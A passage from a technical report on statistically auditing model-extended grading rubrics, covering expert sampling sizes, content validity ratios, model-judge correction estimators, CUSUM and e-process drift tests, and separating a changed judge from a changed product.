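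Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that auditor $j$ accepts criterion $i$, $a_i$ is how acceptable the criterion is, and $\lambda_j$ is the auditor's severity. Suppose an auditor with severity 0 accepts a typical criterion 95% of the time. If the auditor's severity rises to 1, the rejection rate rises from 5% to 12.5% without any change in the criteria.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) argues that raters can change during an assessment and that a rating can depend on the items just before it, whereas the standard model treats rater severity as constant. Giving each auditor the items in a different random order keeps these effects from falling on the same criteria every time.

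A change of reviewers can distort a trend even more. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers' scores for 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and the stricter one joined in May. The raw scores showed almost no trend (0.002 standard deviations a month), but scores adjusted for the reviewers showed that the agent had improved by about 0.10 standard deviations a month.

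One correction per reviewer would not have been enough, because the gap between the two reviewers was 1.40 standard deviations for delays in the agent's speech but only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation. They mostly agreed on whether something had happened, such as a frozen video, but disagreed on degree, such as whether a pause was too long. Auditors will probably differ more on how much a criterion matters than on whether it is correct, so the team should estimate severity separately for each question.

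Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches. This helps distinguish differences between reviewers from changes in the work they review. But if all the reviewers become stricter together, the scores look the same as if the agent had got worse.

Having auditors re-rate old criteria can reveal a shift in standards that they all share, because the text of those criteria hasn't changed. Suppose auditors reject 2% of new criteria in the first round and 6% in the fourth. In the fourth round they also re-rate a sample of first-round criteria and now reject 5% of those. Of the 4-point rise in the rejection rate, 3 points come from the change in the auditors' standards and 1 point comes from the change in the criteria.

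The repeats should be a random sample. If the team chose criteria that auditors had rejected, some would get higher ratings the second time because the original rejection was a slip. Auditors may also remember their answers. To avoid this, the team can hold back part of the first-round sample and show it in a later round. If nobody needs results during training, the team can save every round's criteria and have auditors rate them all at the end in random order.

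### The content validity ratio

When a panel votes on whether a criterion is essential, the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, summarises the votes:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts and $n_e$ is the number who call the criterion essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. Suppose ten physicians rate three insulin criteria. All ten call the criterion against freezing essential, eight call the one on separate storage times by insulin type essential, and three call the one on rolling cloudy insulin essential. The ratios are 1, 0.6 and −0.4.

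Researchers usually keep an item only if its ratio exceeds what chance would produce. A medical-education study, *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale* (2026), required a ratio of at least 0.62 from ten experts. Eight votes give 0.6 and nine give 0.8, so an item would need nine votes, and the storage times would fall just short.

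Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, point out that nobody ever reported how the original thresholds were calculated. A sensible substitute is to set the threshold by how often random votes would reach it. If each of ten experts decided by coin flip, eight or more would say "essential" 5.5% of the time, and nine or more 1.1%. On a panel of 13, ten or more would do so 4.6% of the time, which agrees with the ten-vote threshold that *Development of a survey form through Delphi study about adverse events* takes from Ayre and Scally's table.

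Five experts can meet this standard only if they are unanimous. Three can't meet it even then, because three random voters would all say "essential" one time in eight. A team with few experts should therefore use the ratio only for a few influential criteria.

A low ratio also doesn't make a criterion invalid, because most of a good rubric may be useful but not essential. The team can learn more by comparing the seed criteria with the added ones than by applying a cut-off. If the seed criteria average 0.6 and the additions average 0, the additions are shifting the list towards things the experts consider optional.

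The result also depends on how a team summarises ratings across the whole list. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers summarised a related measure, the share of experts who rate an item relevant, in two ways, often without saying which they had used. One method averages the shares across items, and the other reports the proportion of items that every expert rated relevant. If four of five experts approve each of ten criteria, the first method gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.

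### How many criteria to rate

A list can contain invalid criteria even if experts find none in a random sample. If they check $n$ randomly chosen criteria and all are valid, the 95% upper bound on the list's invalid rate is the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or about $3/n$. Finding no invalid criteria in a sample of 60 therefore rules out rates above about 5%, while ruling out rates above about 1% takes a sample of 300.

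To find out whether the rate has risen from 1% to 5% between two rounds, a team needs more. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of criteria per round is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0099 + 0.0475}{0.0016} \approx 280$$

Allowing for the small number of invalid criteria raises the required sample to about 330 criteria a round. With 170 a round, close to the size of EvoRubric's audit, the same rise would be statistically significant only about 60% of the time.

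These figures assume that errors are independent across criteria. If the sample has nine criteria from each prompt and their errors have a correlation of 0.08, the required sample rises from 280 criteria to about 460. Drawing one criterion from each of many prompts avoids the increase, but the results then need weighting by the number of criteria each prompt has.

The task is easier if the team only needs to know whether the current rate of invalid criteria exceeds a fixed tolerance of 1%. Experts judge 110 criteria, and the team raises an alarm if four or more are invalid. This test raises an alarm 2.5% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and 81% of the time if it is 5%.

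When rejection rates are this low, a single expert's mistake matters. The ConRub-Med experts agreed on the validity of 99.3% of the criteria, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50 because each expert rejected two of the 272 criteria and they had only one of those in common. A second expert can check every rejection for mistakes, but this lowers the measured rejection rate unless some acceptances are checked too.

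One round's sheet might look like this:

| Items | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New added criteria, chosen at random | 280 | Estimate the share that is invalid or unimportant |
| Seed criteria | 60 | Show how strict the auditors are with the experts' own list |
| Criteria from earlier rounds | 40 | Show large changes in the auditors |
| Planted controls | 20 | Check attention |

If a quarter of the 400 items go to two auditors and the rest to one, the round takes 500 ratings. At two minutes each, that is about 17 hours of expert time.

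### Letting a model rate everything

A model can rate the whole list cheaply, but its ratings may be wrong. In two-stage sampling, the model rates every criterion and experts rate a random part, which the team uses to correct the model's total. The doubly robust estimator does this:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - m_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of criteria, $m_i$ is 1 if the model labels criterion $i$ invalid and 0 if not, and $y_i$ is the experts' answer. The probability $\pi_i$ is the chance that criterion $i$ is selected for expert review, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if the experts rated it and 0 otherwise. When every criterion has the same chance, the second term is the average difference between the experts' and the model's answers on the sample.

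Suppose the model labels 4% of all criteria invalid. On the sample the experts reviewed, the model labels 6% invalid and the experts label 9% invalid. The model's rate is 3 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all criteria is 4% + (9% − 6%) = 7%. The experts' 9% is probably too high for the full list, because their sample happened to contain a larger share of criteria that the model labels invalid than the full list does.

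A "doubly robust" estimate is sound if either the model's predictions or the selection probabilities are right. Since the team sets the probabilities itself, a bad model can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

The gain in precision from combining the model's ratings with the experts' depends on how often they reject the same criteria. Suppose experts rate 200 of 2,000 criteria, confirming 9 of the model's 12 rejections in that sample and adding 9 of their own. The margin of error is then 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the experts' ratings alone. If they confirmed only 3 of the 12, the experts' ratings alone would give a more precise estimate than the combination. A regression that predicts the experts' ratings from the model's largely avoids this problem, because it gives the model's ratings less weight when they are poor predictors.

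Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many expert ratings this design needs. Let $n^*$ be the number required without a model, and $R^2$ the share of the variance in experts' ratings that the model's ratings explain. Kim's formula rearranges to

$$n = \frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/n^* - R^2}$$

With 2,000 items, $n^* = 200$ and $R^2 = 0.7$, experts need to rate only 65. Having the model rate more items can't reduce the experts' share below $n^*(1-R^2)$ items, which is 60 here.

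Assuming an $R^2$ of 0.7 is optimistic when invalid criteria are rare. In the example where experts confirm 9 of 12 rejections, they agree with the model on 94% of criteria, yet $R^2$ is only 0.34. With that value, the formula gives 137 expert ratings instead of 200, a useful reduction but much smaller than one might expect from 94% agreement.

Kim recommends planning with a low value of $R^2$, because a pilot study may overestimate it and so make the audit too small. The method also treats the experts' ratings as correct, so it does not account for auditors who disagree with each other or change their judgments.

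Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, are less optimistic about model judges. They had models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions and used human labels only to estimate each judge's error rates. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and answering model on one benchmark needed fewer human labels than having people check the answers directly, and none did on the other benchmark. In one pairing, the judge was correct on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers but would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been correct almost as often, which is the same problem as with EvoRubric's verifier.

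Kim's design looks better partly because it uses the experts' ratings both directly and to correct the model. It is the safer choice for an audit.

### Where to spend the ratings

Expert review is most useful for the criteria whose validity is hardest to predict. If a criterion has probability $p$ of being invalid given everything the team knows about it, the standard deviation of the expert's answer is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 for a criterion with a 50% chance of being invalid and 0.14 for one with a 2% chance. The most efficient audit selects criteria with probability proportional to this standard deviation, so it would select the first criterion about 3.6 times as often as the second. The estimator then divides each answer by that criterion's selection probability, so selecting doubtful criteria more often doesn't inflate the estimated invalid rate.

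*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates these standard deviations from the human labels as they arrive. Every item always has a minimum chance of being selected. In a simulation with 10,000 items and three model judges, the method needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform sampling for the same precision. It did nearly as well as a rule that used the true standard deviations.

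Simpler rules for choosing items did no better than uniform sampling. Choosing items the judges were unsure about did about as well, and choosing items they disagreed on did markedly worse, probably because judges can disagree on items people find obvious and agree on items people find hard to judge.

Finding bad criteria is a different goal from estimating how many there are. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) sends uncertain verdicts to people for correction. A team can do the same with doubtful criteria, but it should leave those criteria out of the estimate unless it knows each one's chance of selection.

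Dividing the list into groups, or strata, is an easier way to direct expert time. Kim gives an example with two strata of 500 items, where the model's $R^2$ is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The design with the fewest ratings has experts rate 33 items from the first and 61 from the second, 94 in all. By the same formula, sampling both at the same rate would require 101. Kim found reductions of up to 12.9% when the model was much better on one stratum, and barely 2% when the gap was moderate.

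Dividing labels badly among groups can increase error far more than dividing them well reduces it. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, and a few groups held most of the answers. With 200 labels, sampling equally from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, compared with 2.46 when sampling in proportion to group size. Equal numbers make sense only if the team wants a separate figure for each group, such as each medical specialty.

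For a first audit, proportional sampling is probably good enough. Adaptive selection would cut the ratings needed from 280 to about 250 if the 10.4% reduction carried over, but it requires more statistical work and a model that learns from very few invalid examples.

### When the list keeps growing

None of these sampling methods has been tried on a growing list of criteria. Kim's results are calculations, and Choi and colleagues used answers to exam questions. Gao and colleagues used real data with labels for the political leaning of news articles, misinformation in headlines, and people's agreement with a judge's choice between chatbot answers. Their method assumes that human labels contain no errors and that the population stays the same, but a growing rubric changes the population every round.

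The correction from one round can't safely be reused in the next. In the example, the model's estimate was 3 points too low. If the rubric generator later learns to write errors that the model misses, the model's estimate might stay at 4% while the true rate rises to 15%. The old correction would give 7% and miss the rise. Experts therefore need to rate a fresh random sample of new criteria each round.

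The team should also report the rate of invalid criteria among new criteria separately from the rate for the whole list. If 2% of 1,000 older criteria and 8% of 500 new ones are invalid, the rate for the whole list is 4%, so reporting only that figure would understate the latest round's rate by half.

Old ratings remain useful for criteria that stay on the list. But if the team deletes the criteria that experts reject, it has to estimate how many unrated criteria are invalid from all the original ratings, including those for the deleted criteria. Suppose experts rate 100 of 1,000 criteria, find 5 invalid and delete them. The remaining 95 rated criteria are all valid, but the 900 unrated ones probably still include about 45 invalid ones.

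OnlineRubrics uses each added criterion for only one training step, so an audit of the list at the end of training would miss nearly all of them. The system has to log every criterion it uses, with the prompt, the step and the weight, so that the team can sample criteria from the log to rate.

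## Sequential tests and change-point detection

A team that checks its rubric after every update must decide each time whether a drop in agreement with the experts is real or due to chance. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level is designed for one check. If the team tests fresh data after each of 20 updates and the true level of agreement never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Pooling all the data so far before each test lowers this to about 25%, but the chance still rises with each further test.

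Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested a standard confidence bound on simulated yes-or-no data whose true mean never changed. Its error rate stayed within the intended 10% when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance, but soon exceeded 10% when they checked it continually as the data arrived. Splitting the permitted error among the tests prevents this but makes real changes harder to detect. If the total permitted error rate is 5%, the twentieth test must meet a significance level of about 0.00008 under one of the splits they describe.

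### False alarms and delay

Sequential tests allow repeated checking. Many look for a change point, the moment when the distribution of a monitored quantity shifts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give the usual measures of how well these tests work. The average run length is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed, and the false-alarm rate is 1 divided by that number. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. A higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

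With an average run length of 1,000 checks, a training run with 200 checks would have roughly an 18% chance of a false alarm. Average run length suits a system that runs for years, where an occasional false alarm is acceptable. A stricter guarantee limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. This is a better fit for a single training run, because one false alarm could stop expensive work.

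### CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small shortfalls that would not be alarming individually. To detect a fall, it uses

$$C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + (\mu_0 - k) - x_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the result for batch $t$, $\mu_0$ is the baseline, and $k$ is an allowance for harmless variation. The sum starts at 0, and the team raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold.

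Suppose a rubric's verdicts initially agree with experts' on 0.85 of response pairs. The allowance is 0.02, so only agreement below 0.83 adds to the sum. The threshold is 0.10.

| Batch | Agreement | Shortfall from 0.83 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

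The alarm comes at the sixth batch. If each batch has 200 pairs, agreement varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. A rule that alarms only when a single batch falls at least three standard deviations below the baseline would not have alarmed, because no batch had agreement of 0.774 or less.

The same threshold would raise too many false alarms with smaller batches. By a standard approximation, there would be less than one false alarm per thousand batches of 200 pairs, but about one per 25 batches of 50. Teams usually set the allowance to half the fall they want to detect, so an allowance of 0.02 suits a fall of four points. With that allowance, a permanent fall of one point would almost never raise an alarm, which is reasonable only if the team has decided that one point doesn't matter.

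CUSUM also has a form for single verdicts, which sums the logarithm of each verdict's probability after the change divided by its probability before the change. If agreement with the experts falls from 0.85 to 0.78, each disagreement adds 0.38 to the sum and each agreement subtracts 0.09. Shin and colleagues note that no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay, provided the team knows the distributions before and after the change. A team monitoring a rubric rarely meets that condition, because it rarely knows how bad the drift will be.

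The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM, but it compares each result with the running mean of all results so far instead of a fixed baseline. It raises an alarm when the accumulated shortfall has risen far enough above its lowest point. Using the running mean helps when no baseline exists, but a slow decline also lowers that mean, which makes the decline harder to detect.

Both tests need a threshold, and quantities measured during training often change even when nothing is wrong. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) ran CUSUM and Page–Hinkley on signals from self-supervised training and set the thresholds from separate control runs. For one signal, comparing each run with the controls at the same epoch rather than with its own early epochs produced far fewer false alarms and about as many timely alarms. For a rubric, the equivalent control runs would be training runs in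 which the criteria stay fixed.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) propose, in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, running CUSUM charts on how often clinicians disagree with a model judge in random audits. This is close to what a team with an extended rubric needs, but they present no data. They also count a revised rubric as a change in the judge, so an alarm would not show whether the criteria or the model applying them had caused it.

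### Betting that something has changed

E-processes control false alarms without calibration runs or assumptions about the shape of the data. The easiest way to understand one is as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that a score $g$, which lies between 0 and 1, has fallen below its original mean $q_0$. After each score, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

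where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the mean is still $q_0$, the expected multiplier is exactly 1 and the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$. A team that raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how often it checks or when it stops.

The gambler has to choose each bet before seeing the next score and keep it small enough that wealth can't become negative. The scores don't have to be independent, as long as the expected next score, given everything so far, is still $q_0$. This is useful in training, where one step's responses influence the next step's criteria. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues more generally that monitoring should treat a language model's interactions as a dependent process, not as isolated answers.

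Suppose the score falls from 0.50 to exactly 0.45 and the bet size is 1. Each score then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.05. Watching for change in both directions with a total error of 5% requires a threshold of 40, because each direction gets half of the 5%. The number of re-scores needed is

$$\frac{\ln 40}{\ln 1.05} \approx 75.6$$

so the alarm comes at the 76th. A fall to 0.49 would take 371.

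Real scores vary, which slows the growth of the gambler's wealth. If the score alternates between 0.25 and 0.65, the mean is still 0.45, but wealth is multiplied alternately by 1.25 and 0.85 and takes about 122 re-scores to reach 40. Larger bets increase wealth faster when scores are steady but can cause ruinous losses when scores vary. With a bet size of 2, a single score of 1 permanently reduces wealth to zero. In practice, the gambler adjusts the bet size using past scores.

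A late change can also delay the alarm, because the gambler may have lost money before the change. With a bet size of 1 and scores alternating between 0.3 and 0.7, the gambler has only 0.13 units left after 100 scores. If the mean then falls as before, the alarm takes about 189 further re-scores instead of 122.

Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new gambler at every step and combining their wealth. Raising an alarm when the combined wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ guarantees an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$, but no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. They tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. They only had to assume that no margin exceeded 80 points, and did not have to model how scores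 vary.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

*Who Drifted* (June 2026) uses e-processes to find out whether a fall in an AI product's scores comes from the product or from the model judge, which its provider can update without telling anyone.

The main e-process looks for a fall in the product's scores. A cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger judge scores a random 30%. The method uses the stronger judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's. It runs a separate process for each quality, such as helpfulness, within each topic. When the product became slightly worse in one topic, a process that pooled all topics never raised an alarm at sampling rates of 10%, 20% or 30%. At 30%, the separate processes detected the problem in over 70% of simulated runs.

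The other e-process monitors the strong judge, using a reference set of 200 outputs with frozen human labels. At every fifth position in the stream of product outputs, the current judge re-scores one of the 200, chosen at random. The monitored quantity is

$$g = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human score} + 1}{2}$$

with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals 0.5 when judge and human agree, and falls to 0.45 when the judge becomes stricter by a tenth of the scale. The method bets on changes in both directions. Because the outputs are frozen, an alarm must come from a change in the judge or from chance.

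The attribution rule works like this:

- If neither process alarms, nothing has changed.
- If only one alarms, the rule blames the product or the judge accordingly.
- If both alarm, the rule blames the judge, unless the judge's alarm came too long after the product's. The longest permitted wait is called the guard window.

The rule favours the judge as the explanation because a changed judge also distorts the product's scores. A longer guard window allows more time for the judge's process to raise an alarm, but delays any conclusion that the product is at fault.

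The experiments used HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant responses with human ratings, and TL;DR, a dataset of rated summaries. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 outputs from one of these datasets, with a change after the first 300, and each condition had 60 streams. One real change replaced the original judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another gave the original judge a stricter prompt. The simulated product changes replaced outputs in one topic with worse ones that the cheap judge overrated.

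| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version: detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New judge version: median delay, in outputs | 498 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt: blamed on the judge, guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt: median delay, in outputs | 370 | 205 |
| Worse product only: blamed on the product | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| No change: false alarms | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

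(The text of the paper gives 240 of 240 for the stricter prompt on TL;DR, but the rows in its table add up to 120.)

The stricter prompt is the harder test of attribution because it lowers the product's apparent scores. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs, and widening the window to 300 reduced this to 10. The main process raises an alarm about the product only when scores fall, so the new judge version, which was more lenient, could not have caused a false one. In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also become worse. Attributing the change to the judge still counted as correct in those runs, so a team would have to check the product again after fixing the judge.

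The size of the reference set and the rate of re-scoring also affect how well the method works. With 50 frozen outputs and a re-score at every twentieth position, it detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When a larger, synthetic change made the judge harsher, this smaller setup, with a guard window of 50, wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs, because evidence accumulated faster in the main process than in the judge's process and triggered the main alarm first.

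The paper also ran two older methods on the same re-scores. The rolling z-test, which the paper calls standard industry practice, repeats an ordinary test at the 5% significance level on the latest results. The Page–Hinkley test used a threshold set on 60 separate streams that contained no change. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2, then for TL;DR.

| Method | False alarms with no change | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
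|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The new version's 97% on HelpSteer2 seems to conflict with 60 of 60, probably because this comparison leaves out two of the 60 alarms that came before the judge had changed. The z-test's figures fit this explanation, since 16 of its 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 came too early and the other 44 are 73% of the total.

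The z-test's false alarms are strong evidence against repeating an ordinary test. The comparison with Page–Hinkley is narrower because it does not show how a CUSUM with a fixed baseline would have performed. Such a baseline was available, since the original judge had scored the whole reference set.

The featured setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points, sampling with the strong judge for 30, and re-scoring the reference set for 20. Wider guard windows raised the total to between 63% and 73%. A version that cost 21% as much missed most declines in the product. These figures cover only model calls, not the time people spend labelling the reference set.

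The judge's process tracks the average gap between judge and human scores, so it can miss changes that cancel out. On HelpSteer2, the new version lowered the average correctness score by 0.008 but changed 30% of individual scores. A judge that swapped the scores of good and bad answers could leave the average gap unchanged. Monitoring a rubric therefore requires a measure of agreement with the experts, such as how often the rubric gives the higher score to the response the experts prefer.

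### Adapting the method to changing criteria

The adaptation below derives from these methods, and nobody has tested it. *Who Drifted* keeps the criteria fixed, but an extended rubric can change along with its judge. A team can separate the effects of the two changes by scoring the reference set with all four combinations of old or new criteria and old or new judge.

| Agreement with experts | Old judge | New judge |
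|---|---|---|
| Seed criteria | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Extended rubric | 0.80 | 0.76 |

In this invented example, agreement has fallen by nine points in total. Changing only the judge lowers agreement by two points, and changing only the criteria lowers it by five. The remaining two points are lost only when both change, perhaps because the new judge misapplies some of the added criteria. If training continues with the new judge, the relevant effect of the added criteria is the seven-point difference in the right-hand column.

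This requires the old judge to remain available. If its provider has withdrawn it, the team may still have its stored verdicts on the seed criteria but can't get its verdicts on criteria written later. The team can then measure the loss from the additions under the new judge, but not the extra loss from combining the additions with the new judge. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem.

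*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this comparison. Three Claude models graded reports on security weaknesses in simulated computer systems, and a report had to meet every criterion to pass. Depending on the judge, 96% to 100% of correct reports passed with hand-written criteria, but only 0% to 4% passed with model-written criteria, mostly because the model-written criteria required content that the task did not. The choice of criteria therefore affected the pass rate far more than the choice of judge.

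That may not hold for judges from different companies, or for vaguer rubrics. When the same three judges used a general 1-to-5 scale and only a 5 counted as a pass, they passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports.

A changed rubric also differs from a changed judge because the team knows when the rubric changed. The team can re-score the whole reference set after each update and calculate exactly how agreement on those responses has changed, apart from noise in the judge's verdicts. Random re-scoring only saves money. It is harder to tell whether the change also harms agreement on responses outside the set, and the team can't find out by repeatedly scoring the same 200 responses.

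### Testing for harm instead of change

A test for any shift in scores would also raise an alarm when the rubric improves. Podkopaev and Ramdas similarly distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. Their test raises an alarm only when a model's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They applied it to a small network that reads handwritten digits, after distorting the images in several ways. They found that the apparent size of a change is a poor guide to whether it does harm. The only distortion that consistently raised an alarm was moving the digits sideways or up and down, which people would probably consider the mildest.

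A test for whether new rubric criteria do harm can use flip cases, where the new criteria reverse the ranking of two responses. Experts judge randomly chosen flip cases without knowing which rubric ranked which response higher. The gambler bets that the experts prefer the old ranking more than half the time. Each judgment multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 if the experts prefer the old ranking and by 0.5 if they prefer the new one.

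If experts prefer the old order in three flips out of four, wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 1.7, every four flips. It reaches 20 after about 23 flips. If they prefer the *new* order in three out of four, wealth shrinks by more than a factor of five every four flips, so a clear refinement is very unlikely to raise an alarm.

This test could still alarm over a trivial loss. If only 23 of 10,000 pairs flip, the rubric has barely changed, even if most of the flips are bad. To include a tolerance of two points, the team draws pairs at random, whether or not they flip, and multiplies wealth by

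$$1 + 0.3\,(d - 0.02)$$

Here $d$ is 1 for a flip away from the experts' preference, −1 for a flip towards it, and 0 for no flip. If 10% of pairs flip and three-quarters of those flips are away from the experts' preference, agreement falls by five points and the alarm takes about 630 pairs to sound. Experts have to judge only the 63 or so pairs that flip, compared with 23 without the tolerance.

Both tests compare two fixed rubrics. If the rubric keeps changing, the team can carry the wealth over from one update to the next, drawing new pairs after each update and comparing the current rubric with the seed. An alarm then means that the extended rubric was worse than the seed by more than the tolerance at some point since monitoring began.

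Overall agreement can also hide an increase in one type of error. Asgari and colleagues let models revise rubrics over four rounds without human labels. Starting from hand-written criteria, one model added so many requirements that the share of correct reports passing fell from 97% to 6%. Starting from a rubric learned from human labels, the same model deleted an open-ended criterion about missing risks. The rubric then caught only 8% to 25% of reports that omitted an unexpected risk, down from 100%, though it still caught every other planted flaw. A team should therefore run separate tests for good responses that the rubric rejects and bad ones that it accepts.

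The proportion of flawed reports in the reference set matters for the same reason. One model-written rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports, but it would have judged 89% of reports correctly on a set where nine out of ten were flawed.

### Many criteria

Checking each criterion separately shows where the problem is, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to multiply the threshold by the number of tests. *Who Drifted* applies this correction to ten tests (five qualities, two directions each), so with a permitted error of 10%, its threshold on HelpSteer2 is 100 instead of 10.

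With e-processes, this correction increases the number of re-scores much less than it raises the threshold, because wealth grows by multiplication. Monitoring 1,000 criteria for a fall, with a total error of 5%, raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000. In the earlier example, where each re-score multiplies wealth by 1.05, the number of re-scores needed for a criterion rises from 62 to 203. The larger burden is the re-scoring itself, since 1,000 criteria at 203 re-scores each would take about 200,000 judge calls.

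A team can also average the wealth of all the gamblers. Shin and colleagues note that such an average keeps the same guarantee for their detectors. The average is at least the largest gambler's wealth divided by the number of gamblers, so an alarm based on it comes no later than one from the corrected separate tests. The alarm can come much earlier if several criteria have drifted, but it does not show which ones.

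If the list of criteria keeps growing, the team can't know the final number of tests in advance. It can reserve part of the permitted error for each round, such as half for the first round's criteria, a quarter for the next round's, and so on. Detecting drift in later criteria then takes much more evidence. Most teams would probably do better to test overall agreement first and examine individual criteria only after an alarm.

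### Slow drift

Some rubrics may change by small steps that each look harmless. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) followed the criteria that a system prioritised while improving AI agents. It measured the overlap between sets of criteria, counting those in both sets as a share of those in either. Overlap with the initial set fell sharply in the early rounds and stayed low, while overlap between consecutive rounds fell at first and then rose to a fairly high level. A team that compared each round only with the one before would conclude that the criteria were settling down, and miss how far they had moved from the start. (The paper treats this movement as useful adaptation, and overlap alone can't show whether it was.)

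CUSUM can detect slow drift if the baseline stays fixed. Suppose agreement starts at 0.85 and falls by half a percentage point with every batch. With the allowance and threshold from the earlier example, CUSUM raises the alarm at the tenth batch, when agreement is 0.80. If the team reset the baseline to the latest result after each accepted update, every fall would be smaller than the allowance, so CUSUM would never raise the alarm.

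A test for drift needs a baseline that doesn't move with the rubric, and agreement between the seed criteria and the experts can serve as one. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work under a professional's direction, instead recommends recalculating the baseline for past scores when evaluation criteria shift. That is sensible for a dashboard of scores, because a changed rubric makes old scores hard to compare with new ones.

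Averaging over the whole history also delays alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for gradual change by testing the average error since monitoring began. If agreement falls by half a point per batch, the loss reaches five points at batch 10, but the average loss does not pass five points until batch 20, when the current loss is ten. Statistical uncertainty would delay the alarm further. Any method takes longer to detect a smaller harm. With the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in error.

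### Responses that the frozen set lacks

A frozen set can only reveal problems with the kinds of response it contains. Asgari and colleagues tested a rule that accepted a revised rubric if it did no significant damage on labelled reports from four simulated systems. The rule accepted one revision that changed no verdicts on those reports. On reports from eight other systems, the same revision lowered the share of correct reports that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%. A sequential test on the four original systems would also have missed this drop, because none of their verdicts changed.

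Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend using fixed cases and also having clinicians review fresh ones. They give the example of an AI scribe that starts leaving follow-up instructions out of patients' notes. If the rubric has no criterion on follow-up, the judge's scores stay steady, and only a clinician who reads recent notes will notice.

With fresh responses, agreement may also fall because the policy's new responses are harder to judge. Scoring the same responses with the seed criteria helps separate this cause from a problem with the added criteria. The added criteria are probably the cause if agreement falls only under the extended rubric, but probably not if it falls equally under both rubrics. A flip test on pairs of fresh responses already includes this comparison.

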